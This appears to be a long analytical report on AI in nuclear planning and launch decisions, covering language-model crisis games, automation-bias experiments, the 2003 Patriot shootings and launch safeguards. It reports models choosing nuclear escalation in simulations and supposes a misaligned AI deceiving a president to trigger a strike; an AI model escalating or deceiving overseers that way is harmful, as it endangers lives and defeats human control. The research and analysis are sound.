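The two accounts can both be right, since a command can depend on AI to get through its data while the Pentagon as a whole gives most of its attention to other things. General-purpose tools can also reach nuclear planners without a nuclear AI programme, because planning and intelligence analysis are the tasks on Scharre and Depp's list that feed into a strike option. Kimball worries that the speed of AI may weaken human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. He adds that some advocates want automation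 to help with selection at every level of command, "up to and including the president".

### What is known about Russia and China

Much less is public about Russian and Chinese planning tools. In August 2024 Cotton told reporters that American rules prohibit AI from authorising nuclear operations and that Russian and Chinese rules may not (The Washington Times, 2024). His remark about Russia and China was a suspicion about their rules and did not describe any actual system.

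China and the United States issued their joint statement on human control three months later, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. Bresnick (2024) reports in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict? PRC Scholars Think So* that some Chinese scholars also think AI could make a conflict escalate. But the promises of human control do not cover the earlier stages of planning, and outsiders would have little chance of finding out whether either country uses AI to choose targets or draft strike options.

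### AI-supported targeting in the 2026 Iran war

In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, a conventional war, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which made targeting much faster, as Agahi recounts. Both tasks are also part of nuclear planning.

On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi treats it as an example of what can happen when a military relies on AI-generated assessments without adequately checking the intelligence behind them. The military used AI in the wider campaign, but that does not show that an AI system selected the school, or that people would have avoided the error without one. Officers compiling a target list by hand could also include a school because of old or mislabelled data. The strike is only weak evidence about AI without an investigation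 into how the school got onto the target list, what the software contributed and what the reviewers checked.

The comparison with nuclear planning is also imperfect because nuclear planners usually have years to check a target, while planners in a fast air campaign may have hours. That difference would shrink if software reordered nuclear target lists during a crisis, as in the "adaptive targeting" that Saltini and colleagues describe.

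The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a strongly critical article from June 2026, argues from government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements that the intelligence tools used in Iran are now coming to the nuclear arsenal. Its main concern is operations "left of launch", meaning cyberattacks, sabotage or strikes that stop an enemy's missile before it takes off. AI could help predict when another state was about to launch and find the equipment to attack. Such an operation need not involve a nuclear weapon, so the human-only rule would not apply. Yet a government that saw someone disabling its missiles might conclude it had to fire the rest or lose them.

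### Language models in nuclear crisis games

Several research groups have tested how language models handle nuclear choices. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) was an early example that used invented countries. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases the resulting arms races ended in nuclear use. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their answers.

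A more detailed study at King's College London, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that resemble the Cold War superpowers. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

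In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are intended for the battlefield. Claude did so in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war was rare, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, and the simulation's accident rule, which sometimes makes a move more extreme at random, raised it to the maximum.

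GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a time limit and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. If it explains much of it, a model that seemed restrained in peacetime planning exercises might behave differently in a launch-on-warning scenario, where there is always a deadline.

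Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Escalation questions had five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options reshuffled each time, which produced about 380,000 answers.

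None of the eight models recommended nuclear use in as many as 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. They recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. Across all the models, the combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

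Asking the same question again often changed the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The order of the options had little effect on escalation questions, but on two-option questions about arms control, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick chose the option listed second 65% of the time. A model with that bias would be poorly suited to choosing from a list of options that another program had already ordered.

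Language can also affect whether a model launches. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to the only nuclear power in a two-player game. Launching wins the game at once, and the opponent cannot retaliate. Each model played three scenarios in four languages, 30 times each, and the launch rate ranged from 0% to 100%. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of the English runs and 17% of the Japanese ones. When its own side was already winning, it launched in 40% of the English runs, and in 93% when it was also instructed to do all its reasoning in English. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

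| Study | Models | Amount of testing | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | Tactical use in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers, including other nuclear topics | Use in under 2% of escalation answers, threats in 8% to 22% |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs for each model, scenario and language | Launch in 0% to 100% of runs |

### Why a game does not predict a deployed system

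All three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of runs in each of Touchent's conditions, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, and recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its escalation answers in Jensen and colleagues' study. Because the rates vary so widely for one model, they must depend heavily on how the researchers set up the choice.

Payne's rules reward escalation. Each turn, the side that takes the more extreme action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead wins the game. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne finds this somewhat alarming and suggests that training may make it hard for the models to concede, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The scoring may be a simpler explanation, because a model that conceded would usually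 have lost territory. Accidents also raised the totals, and 86% of the games had at least one.

Touchent made launching the winning move to test whether a model would hold back anyway. The prompts do not mention civilians or ethics, and they present the choice as a move in an academic board game, because several models refuse when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model may therefore launch often partly because it takes the scenario to be a game.

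The models in these experiments also had a different job from the one STRATCOM describes. Payne's models acted as national leaders, and those in the other two studies recommended a single action. A planning tool is more likely to summarise reports, estimate damage or draft several options for a human staff. A model's choices in the experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would do this work. For example, a model that never recommends a nuclear strike could still leave crucial information out of an intelligence summary.

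Jensen and colleagues warn that the instructions, documents and software around a deployed model could change its behaviour, and they say that someone independent should test each complete system. Their benchmark lacks answers from human experts to the same questions, so it cannot show whether people would have threatened nuclear force more or less often than the models. Developers have already replaced the models in all three studies with newer ones, as Payne expected.

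Because of these limits, the 2% figure is not evidence that a STRATCOM tool would be safe, nor is the 95% figure evidence that it would push for war. The inconsistency is probably the finding most relevant to real advisers. If two officers ask the same model the same question and only one gets a recommendation to use nuclear weapons, the president's briefing may depend on which officer wrote it. A summarising or targeting tool could have a similar flaw, which its developers can check for before anyone relies on the tool.

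### The case for using these tools

Supporters of using AI can point to weaknesses in how people do this work now, which keeping AI out would not remove. During a crisis, analysts may be unable to process all the satellite, radar and intelligence data in time, and Agahi thinks AI could combine these sources and give officials a clearer understanding of the threat. Cotton made a similar argument about planning and command, warning that leaders without common, trusted data may have to act on incomplete or contradictory information.

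AI could also give a president more options. A president might now have to choose among prepared options that fit the situation badly, and faster planning could produce a smaller or non-nuclear alternative in time. Experimental evidence gives some support to the idea that models can suggest options outside a fixed list. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "none of the above" added, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. They mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

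A third argument, made by Payne, is that crisis games between models can help people understand escalation, since models can play thousands of games at little cost and researchers cannot put human leaders through a nuclear crisis. A government could use such games to test an alliance commitment or look for situations in which deterrence fails. In Payne's tournament, opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. Opponents came to rely on GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint and lost when it escalated just before a deadline. A leader who had studied these games might be slower to assume that a nuclear threat would make an adversary retreat.

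This would be a useful lesson only if human leaders behave similarly. Payne accepts that the games need calibration against known patterns of human reasoning. That is difficult for the most important decision, whether to use nuclear weapons, because no state has ever used them in a crisis between great powers. Planners can use the games to find possibilities they have overlooked, but not to get reliable probabilities for a damage estimate or a presidential briefing.

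The supporters' case is strongest for peacetime work, because planners have time to trace a target back to the original report, ask the model the same question several times, reorder the options and look for any missing from the list. Jensen and colleagues recommend several of these checks for testing models, and a planning staff could apply them to its own tools. In a crisis, the same checks would take minutes that the president needs to decide.

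## How people decide when a machine advises them and minutes remain

The human-only rule protects against a mistaken or misaligned AI only if the person who gives the launch order also makes the judgement behind it. A president who reads an AI assessment and has no time to check it still decides whether to launch, but much of the judgement comes from the software.

People can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on AI advice more than its reliability justifies. This bias can lead someone to act on a wrong output, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. In algorithm aversion, a person discards the advice in favour of their own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is better.

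The standard military example of algorithm aversion is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the same case to argue that flaws in how the military buys and develops software contribute to accidents, so the crew's psychology may be only part of the explanation.

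In a nuclear crisis, an officer's distrust of AI might prevent a war if the software gives a false warning, but it might help to start one if the software has correctly labelled a warning as false.

### What meaningful human control would require

For human control to be meaningful, a person who is supposed to catch a machine's mistakes needs at least:

- time to think about the advice and ask questions about it
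- independent information, meaning evidence that has not passed through the same software
- an understanding of how the system works, where it tends to fail, and what will happen once they give an order
- a real option to refuse, which they know about and can choose without being rushed or shamed out of it

One missing item can make the others useless. A president who has an hour to think and understands AI well still cannot catch a false report if all the president's information comes from the program that produced the report.

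### Experiments on following bad advice

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a partly obscured picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the researchers described the source as thoroughly tested or still in testing. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

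People who knew least about AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with some background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that people learn its limits as they learn more. People also switched more often when the task was harder, and less often if they had done well during practice.

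These rates measure reliance on advice, which is a bias only when it is unwarranted. The estimate for the most knowledgeable participants is less certain than the others because only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model puts the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

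Training may explain the gap between cadets and civilians, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI did not remove the gap. However, the civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

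The two groups rejected correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias, but their numbers may not support this. They say the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The cadets completed 1,180 easier trials, and about 44% of those, or roughly 519, should have had AI advice. The analysis has 516 trials, so it seems to include some in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right. Cadets who kept their answers in those trials weren't rejecting advice, so the true rate of aversion could be much lower.

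### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Real crews have made fatal mistakes with automated advice. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, and killed three airmen.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is an insider's account by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The Patriot operated in crowded airspace, and the early guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. The Army reversed that guidance after using the mode against Iraqi missiles in the 1991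 Gulf War.

In 2003, friendly flights far outnumbered missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* cites a Defense Science Board count of 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks in the first 30 days. With so few real attacks, even a small rate of misidentification would have put many friendly planes at risk, and most nuclear warnings are false for the same reason.

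A Patriot crew shot down the Tornado on the night of 22 March as it returned to its base in Kuwait. The crew's system had wrongly identified the plane as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The British government's statement to Parliament in Hansard (2004) lists several contributing factors. The device that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had failed, the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad, and its rules of engagement did not protect friendly planes without a working device.

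Commanders then added a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone had taken a second look. The system shot down the F-18 under this arrangement. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and the officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

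An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do. He blames the Army for trusting the system naively and for failing to prepare crews to supervise it. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* also names automation bias among the crews as a main contributor. The official British explanation puts more weight on equipment and rules. The two explanations are compatible, because faulty criteria produced the wrong label and the crew had too little reason or time to question it.

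The Tornado case is an imperfect guide to nuclear launch because the Patriot could fire without human approval, and the American launch sequence has no such default. The F-18 case is closer because a person had to give an order before anything could fire, and he gave it without understanding what it would do. So a required human approval can fail to stop a machine's error.

### People playing a president under attack

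The Nuclear Biscuit is a virtual-reality simulation that puts participants in the role of the president during an apparent Russian attack. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt designed it and collected data from September to December 2021. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington as participants.

*'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021) describes playing the president in a simulated nuclear alert. A siren goes off and an officer takes the president to an underground situation room. Sensors have detected 299 missiles, with high confidence that they are heading for the United States, and about two million Americans may die. A clock counts down to the loss of the land-based missile force. The president receives three options, which would kill 5 to 15 million, 10 to 25 million or 30 to 45 million people. People interrupt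 each other throughout, and an aide asks how the president could face the country after failing to respond.

Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, an interview with Weiner, that two-thirds of participants chose to launch, even when someone had warned them of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Kütt told Borger in 2021 that "only very few decided not to respond". The remaining third may therefore include people who chose another response, such as Borger, who ordered a strike only if the missiles landed and proved to be real. Weiner thought some people picked an option just to get the experience over with.

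No AI advises the president in the *Nuclear Biscuit* simulation (Weiner and Kütt, 2025). It is relevant because the human-only rule relies on people to resist a false warning, and most participants did not resist an uncertain one. The published results do not include a version with an hour to decide, so they cannot show how many participants would have waited given more time. Participants also knew that nobody would die, which could have made them more willing to launch. Weiner and Kütt have deposited transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews, so other researchers can check how participants explained their choices.

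A president can always decline to launch, but advisers might not mention that option. Weiner has also tested whether mentioning it changes people's choices, in a survey experiment described in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. More people chose not to launch when "don't launch" was listed than when they saw only nuclear options. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They apparently preferred not launching all along but did not think of it or did not feel free to ask. A president may therefore be less likely to use the legal right to refuse if advisers don't list it as an option.

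### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Supporters of decision support often assume that the combination will do better than either. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision rather than create something. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse, presumably because they overruled it at the wrong times.

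Nobody knows which of these situations applies to nuclear warning, because there has never been a real attack on which to compare officers with software. The review is still a reason to test the whole team, because good results for the software alone do not show that a commander will use it well.

An AI that can hold a conversation could also change people's minds. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than the human in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Additional training and better prompts made the models more persuasive, but the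 most effective methods also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Political opinions are easier to change than a decision about nuclear war. A president under attack would probably never talk to a chatbot, but the people who write the president's briefing might talk to one for weeks beforehand. The experiments are most relevant to a misaligned system, which could present false claims as fluently as true ones. Today's models are also considerably more capable than those studied.

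### What carries over to officers and presidents

The West Point results are the most relevant to officers, but a cadet identifying planes in a survey is in a very different position from a colonel in a warning centre, who knows the equipment better and has colleagues to consult. Still, experience does not remove automation bias. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* finds that interface design contributes to it even among highly trained pilots.

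Better software could make officers less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. American missile-warning crews deal mostly with false alarms, so they get plenty of practice at doubting what their screens show, and a filter that removed most false alarms would remove most of that practice. The Army faced a similar problem after the Patriot shootings, when a general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

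The evidence is weaker for heads of state. None of these experiments reports results for sitting leaders, and the Nuclear Biscuit team would not tell Borger whether any serving decision-makers had tried the simulation. A president would usually hear an AI assessment from a general, and might not learn that software had produced it. Participants in the aircraft experiments knew when their advice came from an algorithm, so their trust in it may be a poor guide to how much a president would trust the general.

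Presidents could be more careful than the participants because they have far more at stake, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research which found that people become more wary of algorithms as the stakes rise. Presidents have also made grave decisions before, but they have had little practice at this one. Weiner and Kütt found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in a realistic launch drill, although some had discussed the options in table-top exercises. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) argues that the biases behind everyday choices may also affect military and civilian leaders. That seems likely, but nobody has measured how strong the effect is.

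### The case that training can fix this

One could reply that automation bias is a training problem and that militaries know how to train people. The cadets' results partly support this. They were about half as likely as similar civilians to follow wrong advice. They were also more likely to say that AI can be dangerous and less likely to think it more accurate than humans.

Telling people how reliable the advice is may also help. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser "with extensive testing" as for one still in testing, but the label made almost no difference to the matched civilians. An uncertainty display may therefore work only for people who have learned to use it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti in support of designs that make people check the software's output for themselves. They also warn that explanations that are too simple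 or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

There is less evidence on practising the decision not to launch. Weiner's survey suggests that advisers should show "don't launch" as prominently as any strike option, which would take almost no effort. It is unknown whether rehearsing that choice would help a president resist pressure from a general, a siren and a countdown. But the lack of rehearsal is easy to correct with an afternoon of drills in which some warnings are false and the AI summary is sometimes wrong.

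These measures would mainly improve a person's understanding and make refusal easier, but they would not provide more time or a second source of evidence. A well-trained president who suspects that a summary is wrong still needs other evidence to compare it with.

### Six minutes or an hour

Suppose satellites appear to detect an attack and the president has six minutes to respond. An AI program has combined the sensor data and intelligence into one summary, which gives a 90% chance that the attack is real. A general reads it aloud. Everyone on the call has only this summary.

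In the second case, the president has an hour, perhaps because the crisis began with a single explosion overseas rather than hundreds of missiles in flight. The same program produces the same summary, but satellite and radar crews also report directly from their own data, and an intelligence officer who has not read the summary gives a separate view.

| What the president needs | Six minutes, one AI summary | An hour, separate human reports |
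|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough for one or two questions | Enough to trace a claim to its source and call back |
| Independent information | None | Reports from people who read the raw data |
| Understanding of the system | Whatever the president learned beforehand | An expert can explain where the software tends to fail |
| Option to refuse | Legal, but waiting may mean losing the missile silos | Waiting costs less, and an adviser has time to argue for it |

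Adding people to the first call would help less than it might seem. Suppose the summary is wrong and each of three people has a 50% chance of noticing. If they work from separate evidence and judge independently, the chance that all three miss the error is 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they all read the same summary and find the same things convincing, the chance stays at 50%, no matter how many people join. The real figure would lie between the two, and closer to 50% on the first call.

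The extra time helps only if people use it to consult other sources. If the staff spent the hour questioning the same AI, they might become more confident without being better informed, and a persuasive misaligned system would have longer to influence them. A president also does not always have an hour. During an apparent Russian attack, waiting that long means accepting that the warheads, if real, will land before the president decides.

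In both cases, the rule stops the machine from sending the order itself, and a government could truthfully say that a human made the decision. But when people have only six minutes and one summary, the rule does little to stop a false assessment from leading them to give the same order. They have a fair chance of finding the mistake first if they have an hour and separate reports.

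## Two-person rules, launch codes and physical locks

A president's order has to get past codes, locks and crews before a weapon can fire. Engineers and officers have worked on these barriers for more than sixty years, and the barriers are probably the most dependable part of human-only launch authority. They stop unauthorized launches, such as one by a rogue officer or a faulty machine, but they do not check whether a valid order is wise or whether the warning behind it was true.

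### What the two-person rule requires

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, calls the two-person rule the most important part of procedural security. The rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Both must have passed screening of their health, conduct and reliability, and both must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

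The Department of Defense's current policy, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), bars from two-person teams anyone who has learned secrets about how a weapon might be vulnerable to unauthorised detonation. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) lets crews break the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or the weapon, but does not count war plan exercises as emergencies.

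Equipment can also enforce the two-person rule. In the silos of the Titan II, a retired American missile, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both, as Wellerstein notes in *Two-man rule* (2018).

Lewis and Tertrais point out that the term "two-person rule" covers several arrangements. It can mean that two people must turn keys or enter codes, that an official must verify an order alongside the person who gives it, or that missiles and their warheads have separate chains of command. A country can therefore have a two-person rule without giving a second person a say in whether to use nuclear weapons.

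### Codes, locks and switches

The codes in a launch order either authenticate it or unlock the weapons. Each crew keeps its authentication card sealed in a safe until an order arrives, so an officer should not be able to learn in advance what a genuine order would contain.

A permissive action link is a coded lock, in or attached to a weapon system, that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Bellovin (2004) cites a weapons designer who described bypassing one as very difficult. American long-range missiles and bombers have a similar control for the whole system, so their crews cannot use the weapons without an outside code that arrives with the president's order.

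Modern American warheads also contain "stronglinks", switches that isolate the firing circuit until they receive a unique pattern of electrical pulses. One of them responds to a signal of human intent, which the weapon cannot store and a person has to enter. This is the closest the hardware comes to a human-only rule. But the designers chose patterns that lightning or static electricity would not produce by chance, and the switch would respond the same way to a computer program that sent the right pattern.

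In normal conditions, the Department of Defense limits the chance of a nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals to one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million before the weapon receives its enabling signals. Neither limit covers the chance that a president orders a launch by mistake.

### How crews act together

Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, the crew casts one vote to launch, and two votes are enough. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would still launch if six of the ten officers refused.

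This voting system is a neat answer to the conflict between "always" and "never". Suppose each crew has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to vote, independently of the others. An authorised launch fails only if fewer than two crews vote:

0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.0005, or about 1 in 2,200

If all five crews had to vote, the launch would fail 41% of the time. If one vote were enough, a single rogue crew with the codes could launch.

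An officer quoted in Wiese's undated Air Force article, *The myth of the big red button*, says that one crew cannot launch by itself. However, Lewis and Tertrais, citing a letter by former missile launch officer Bruce Blair, say that the two officers in one control centre can launch up to 50 missiles in some circumstances. A command aircraft can also launch the missiles if the control centres are out of action.

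On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer each enter their own combination to open a double safe, which holds the authentication card and the firing key. The launch takes four officers. Bomber crews must enter a code from outside into a circuit before they can arm their weapons.

### Why the locks came in and who resisted them

President Truman took control of nuclear weapons in 1945 partly to restrain his generals, but the weapons had no locks, so he had to rely on the generals' obedience. President Eisenhower loosened that control because the military had little early warning and no efficient way to send a president's order. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons in a major attack if they had no time or no means to reach him. Later presidents withdrew such permissions, and the last formal one appears to have ended in 1992.

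The push for locks began with the nuclear weapons that the United States had placed with NATO allies in Europe. With a coded switch, an ally could hold a weapon but not use it without the code. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), President Kennedy ordered such devices for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those of American forces. Bellovin says the locks also guard against terrorists, enemy countries and rogue American troops, but that allies were the original reason for them.

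Kennedy's order did not extend to the Minuteman missiles in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until a feasibility study was ready. SAC, which operated the missiles, worried less about an unauthorised launch than about delaying an authorised one, according to Blair's account in IFLScience.

Blair's best-known claim is that until 1977 the secret code for unlocking Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with official documents. A 1973 technical manual says the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has no step for changing them. The 1978 checklist adds a step for entering an unlock code. SAC's history for 1977 describes removing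 the code from the control centres, so that crews would have to get it from the launch order.

The manual describes only normal conditions and would not settle the matter alone, but together with the checklists and the history it makes Blair's account much more convincing than the denial. Even with the code set to zeros, one person could not launch, because the crews still had to turn their keys together. However, there was no technical barrier to stop several officers who agreed to launch without an order.

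Money was part of the reason for the 1977 change. SAC wanted fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty. That weakened the two-person rule, and the new lock made up for it. Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along.

American submarines were the last to get such a control. Until 1997, their crews could technically launch without a code from outside, which would have let them retaliate after losing contact with the leadership.

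### Valid orders and false information

The Department of Defense counts a nuclear detonation as unauthorised if the president has not authorised it. A strike that a president orders because of a false warning is therefore authorised. The codes, locks and other safeguards would all allow it, as their designers intended.

The crews are in no position to catch the mistake, because officers in an underground control centre know almost nothing about why an order was given and presume that an order passed down the chain of command is legal. Knight-Boyle notes that the penalty for disobeying a lawful order in wartime can be death.

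In the United States, the two-person rule does not apply to the president's decision to launch. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described his role in a 2021 memorandum to Congress, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. He was in the "chain of communication" for a nuclear launch but not the chain of command. He would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed, but he could not veto it.

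A misaligned AI trying to cause a nuclear strike would therefore probably find it easier to deceive the president than to forge an order. To forge one, it would need current codes and would have to get past the checks at each stage. But a president who believes an attack is under way will supply the codes, and the crews will carry out the order.

### How much a second person helps

Suppose two people must approve a launch, and each wrongly approves 1 time in 100. The chance that both do so is the chance that the first errs, multiplied by the chance that the second errs when the first has:

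P(both err) = P(first errs) × P(second errs, given that the first has)

Suppose each of two people has a 1 in 100 chance of making a particular mistake. If they judge independently, the chance that both make it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If both read the same false display and it would convince anyone, the second person always repeats the first one's mistake, so the chance is 1 in 100. If the second person sees the same display but also speaks to a radar crew, and so catches half of the first person's mistakes, the chance is 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 200.

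| How the second person judges | Chance of repeating the first person's mistake | Chance that both wrongly approve |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Mostly from separate evidence | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| From the same display and one outside call | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| From the same display only | Certain | 1 in 100 |

The benefit of a second person shrinks quickly as the two people become less independent. If the second person catches nine out of ten mistakes, the combined risk is still ten times as high as with full independence.

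Two launch officers who check a message against a sealed card probably rank near the top of the table, at least for judging whether the message is authentic. Each can compare the codes separately, and the card did not come through the machine that delivered the message. A president and a defence secretary who hear the same AI summary rank near the bottom.

### Proposals for a second official's consent

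Several proposals would extend some form of the two-person rule to the president. In *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, Betts and Waxman (2017) propose that for any order to use nuclear weapons first, the secretary of defense certify that it really came from the president and the attorney general certify that it is legal. Either official could delegate this task. Betts and Waxman argue that this would also protect presidential authority, because officers who doubted a strange order would have a lawful way to resolve their doubts. Hackers who inserted a false order would also have to get it past two more people.

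*Rep. Peters Introduces Bill to Limit the President's Authority* (Office of Rep. Scott Peters, 2025) describes a bill that would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. An article published by the Arms Control Association lists a stronger proposal, which would require the president, the vice president and the speaker of the House to agree. Other proposals would only require the president to consult advisers, who could not block the order. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends a full legal and policy review of prepared nuclear options long before a crisis.

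The usual objection to such rules is that they could slow a launch. Betts and Waxman answer it by exempting cases of enemy attack. Knight-Boyle replies that officials might then argue about whether the country was under attack, and that the delay or confusion could weaken deterrence. An enemy might even hope to strike while they were arguing.

She also asks who the second official would be. The secretary of defense is unelected and owes the job to the president, so the secretary might be a weak check with a constitutionally doubtful veto. The official might also be dead, out of reach or unwilling to agree. If the president and the official each had an independent 5% chance of being unreachable, requiring both would raise the chance of having no valid order from 5% to almost 10%. Deputies would reduce that risk, but finding one would take time. Whitlark (2019) also urges caution before Congress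 legislates checks on the president's authority.

The speed objection is weak when a president is considering a first strike, because there is usually time to consult someone. But if the rule exempted enemy attacks, nobody else would have to consent when an AI system falsely reported incoming missiles, because the country would appear to be under attack. To cover this case, the rule would have to apply during launch on warning, when the president has the least time and the second official is most likely to be relying on the same display. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, there has been little systematic comparison of the proposals.

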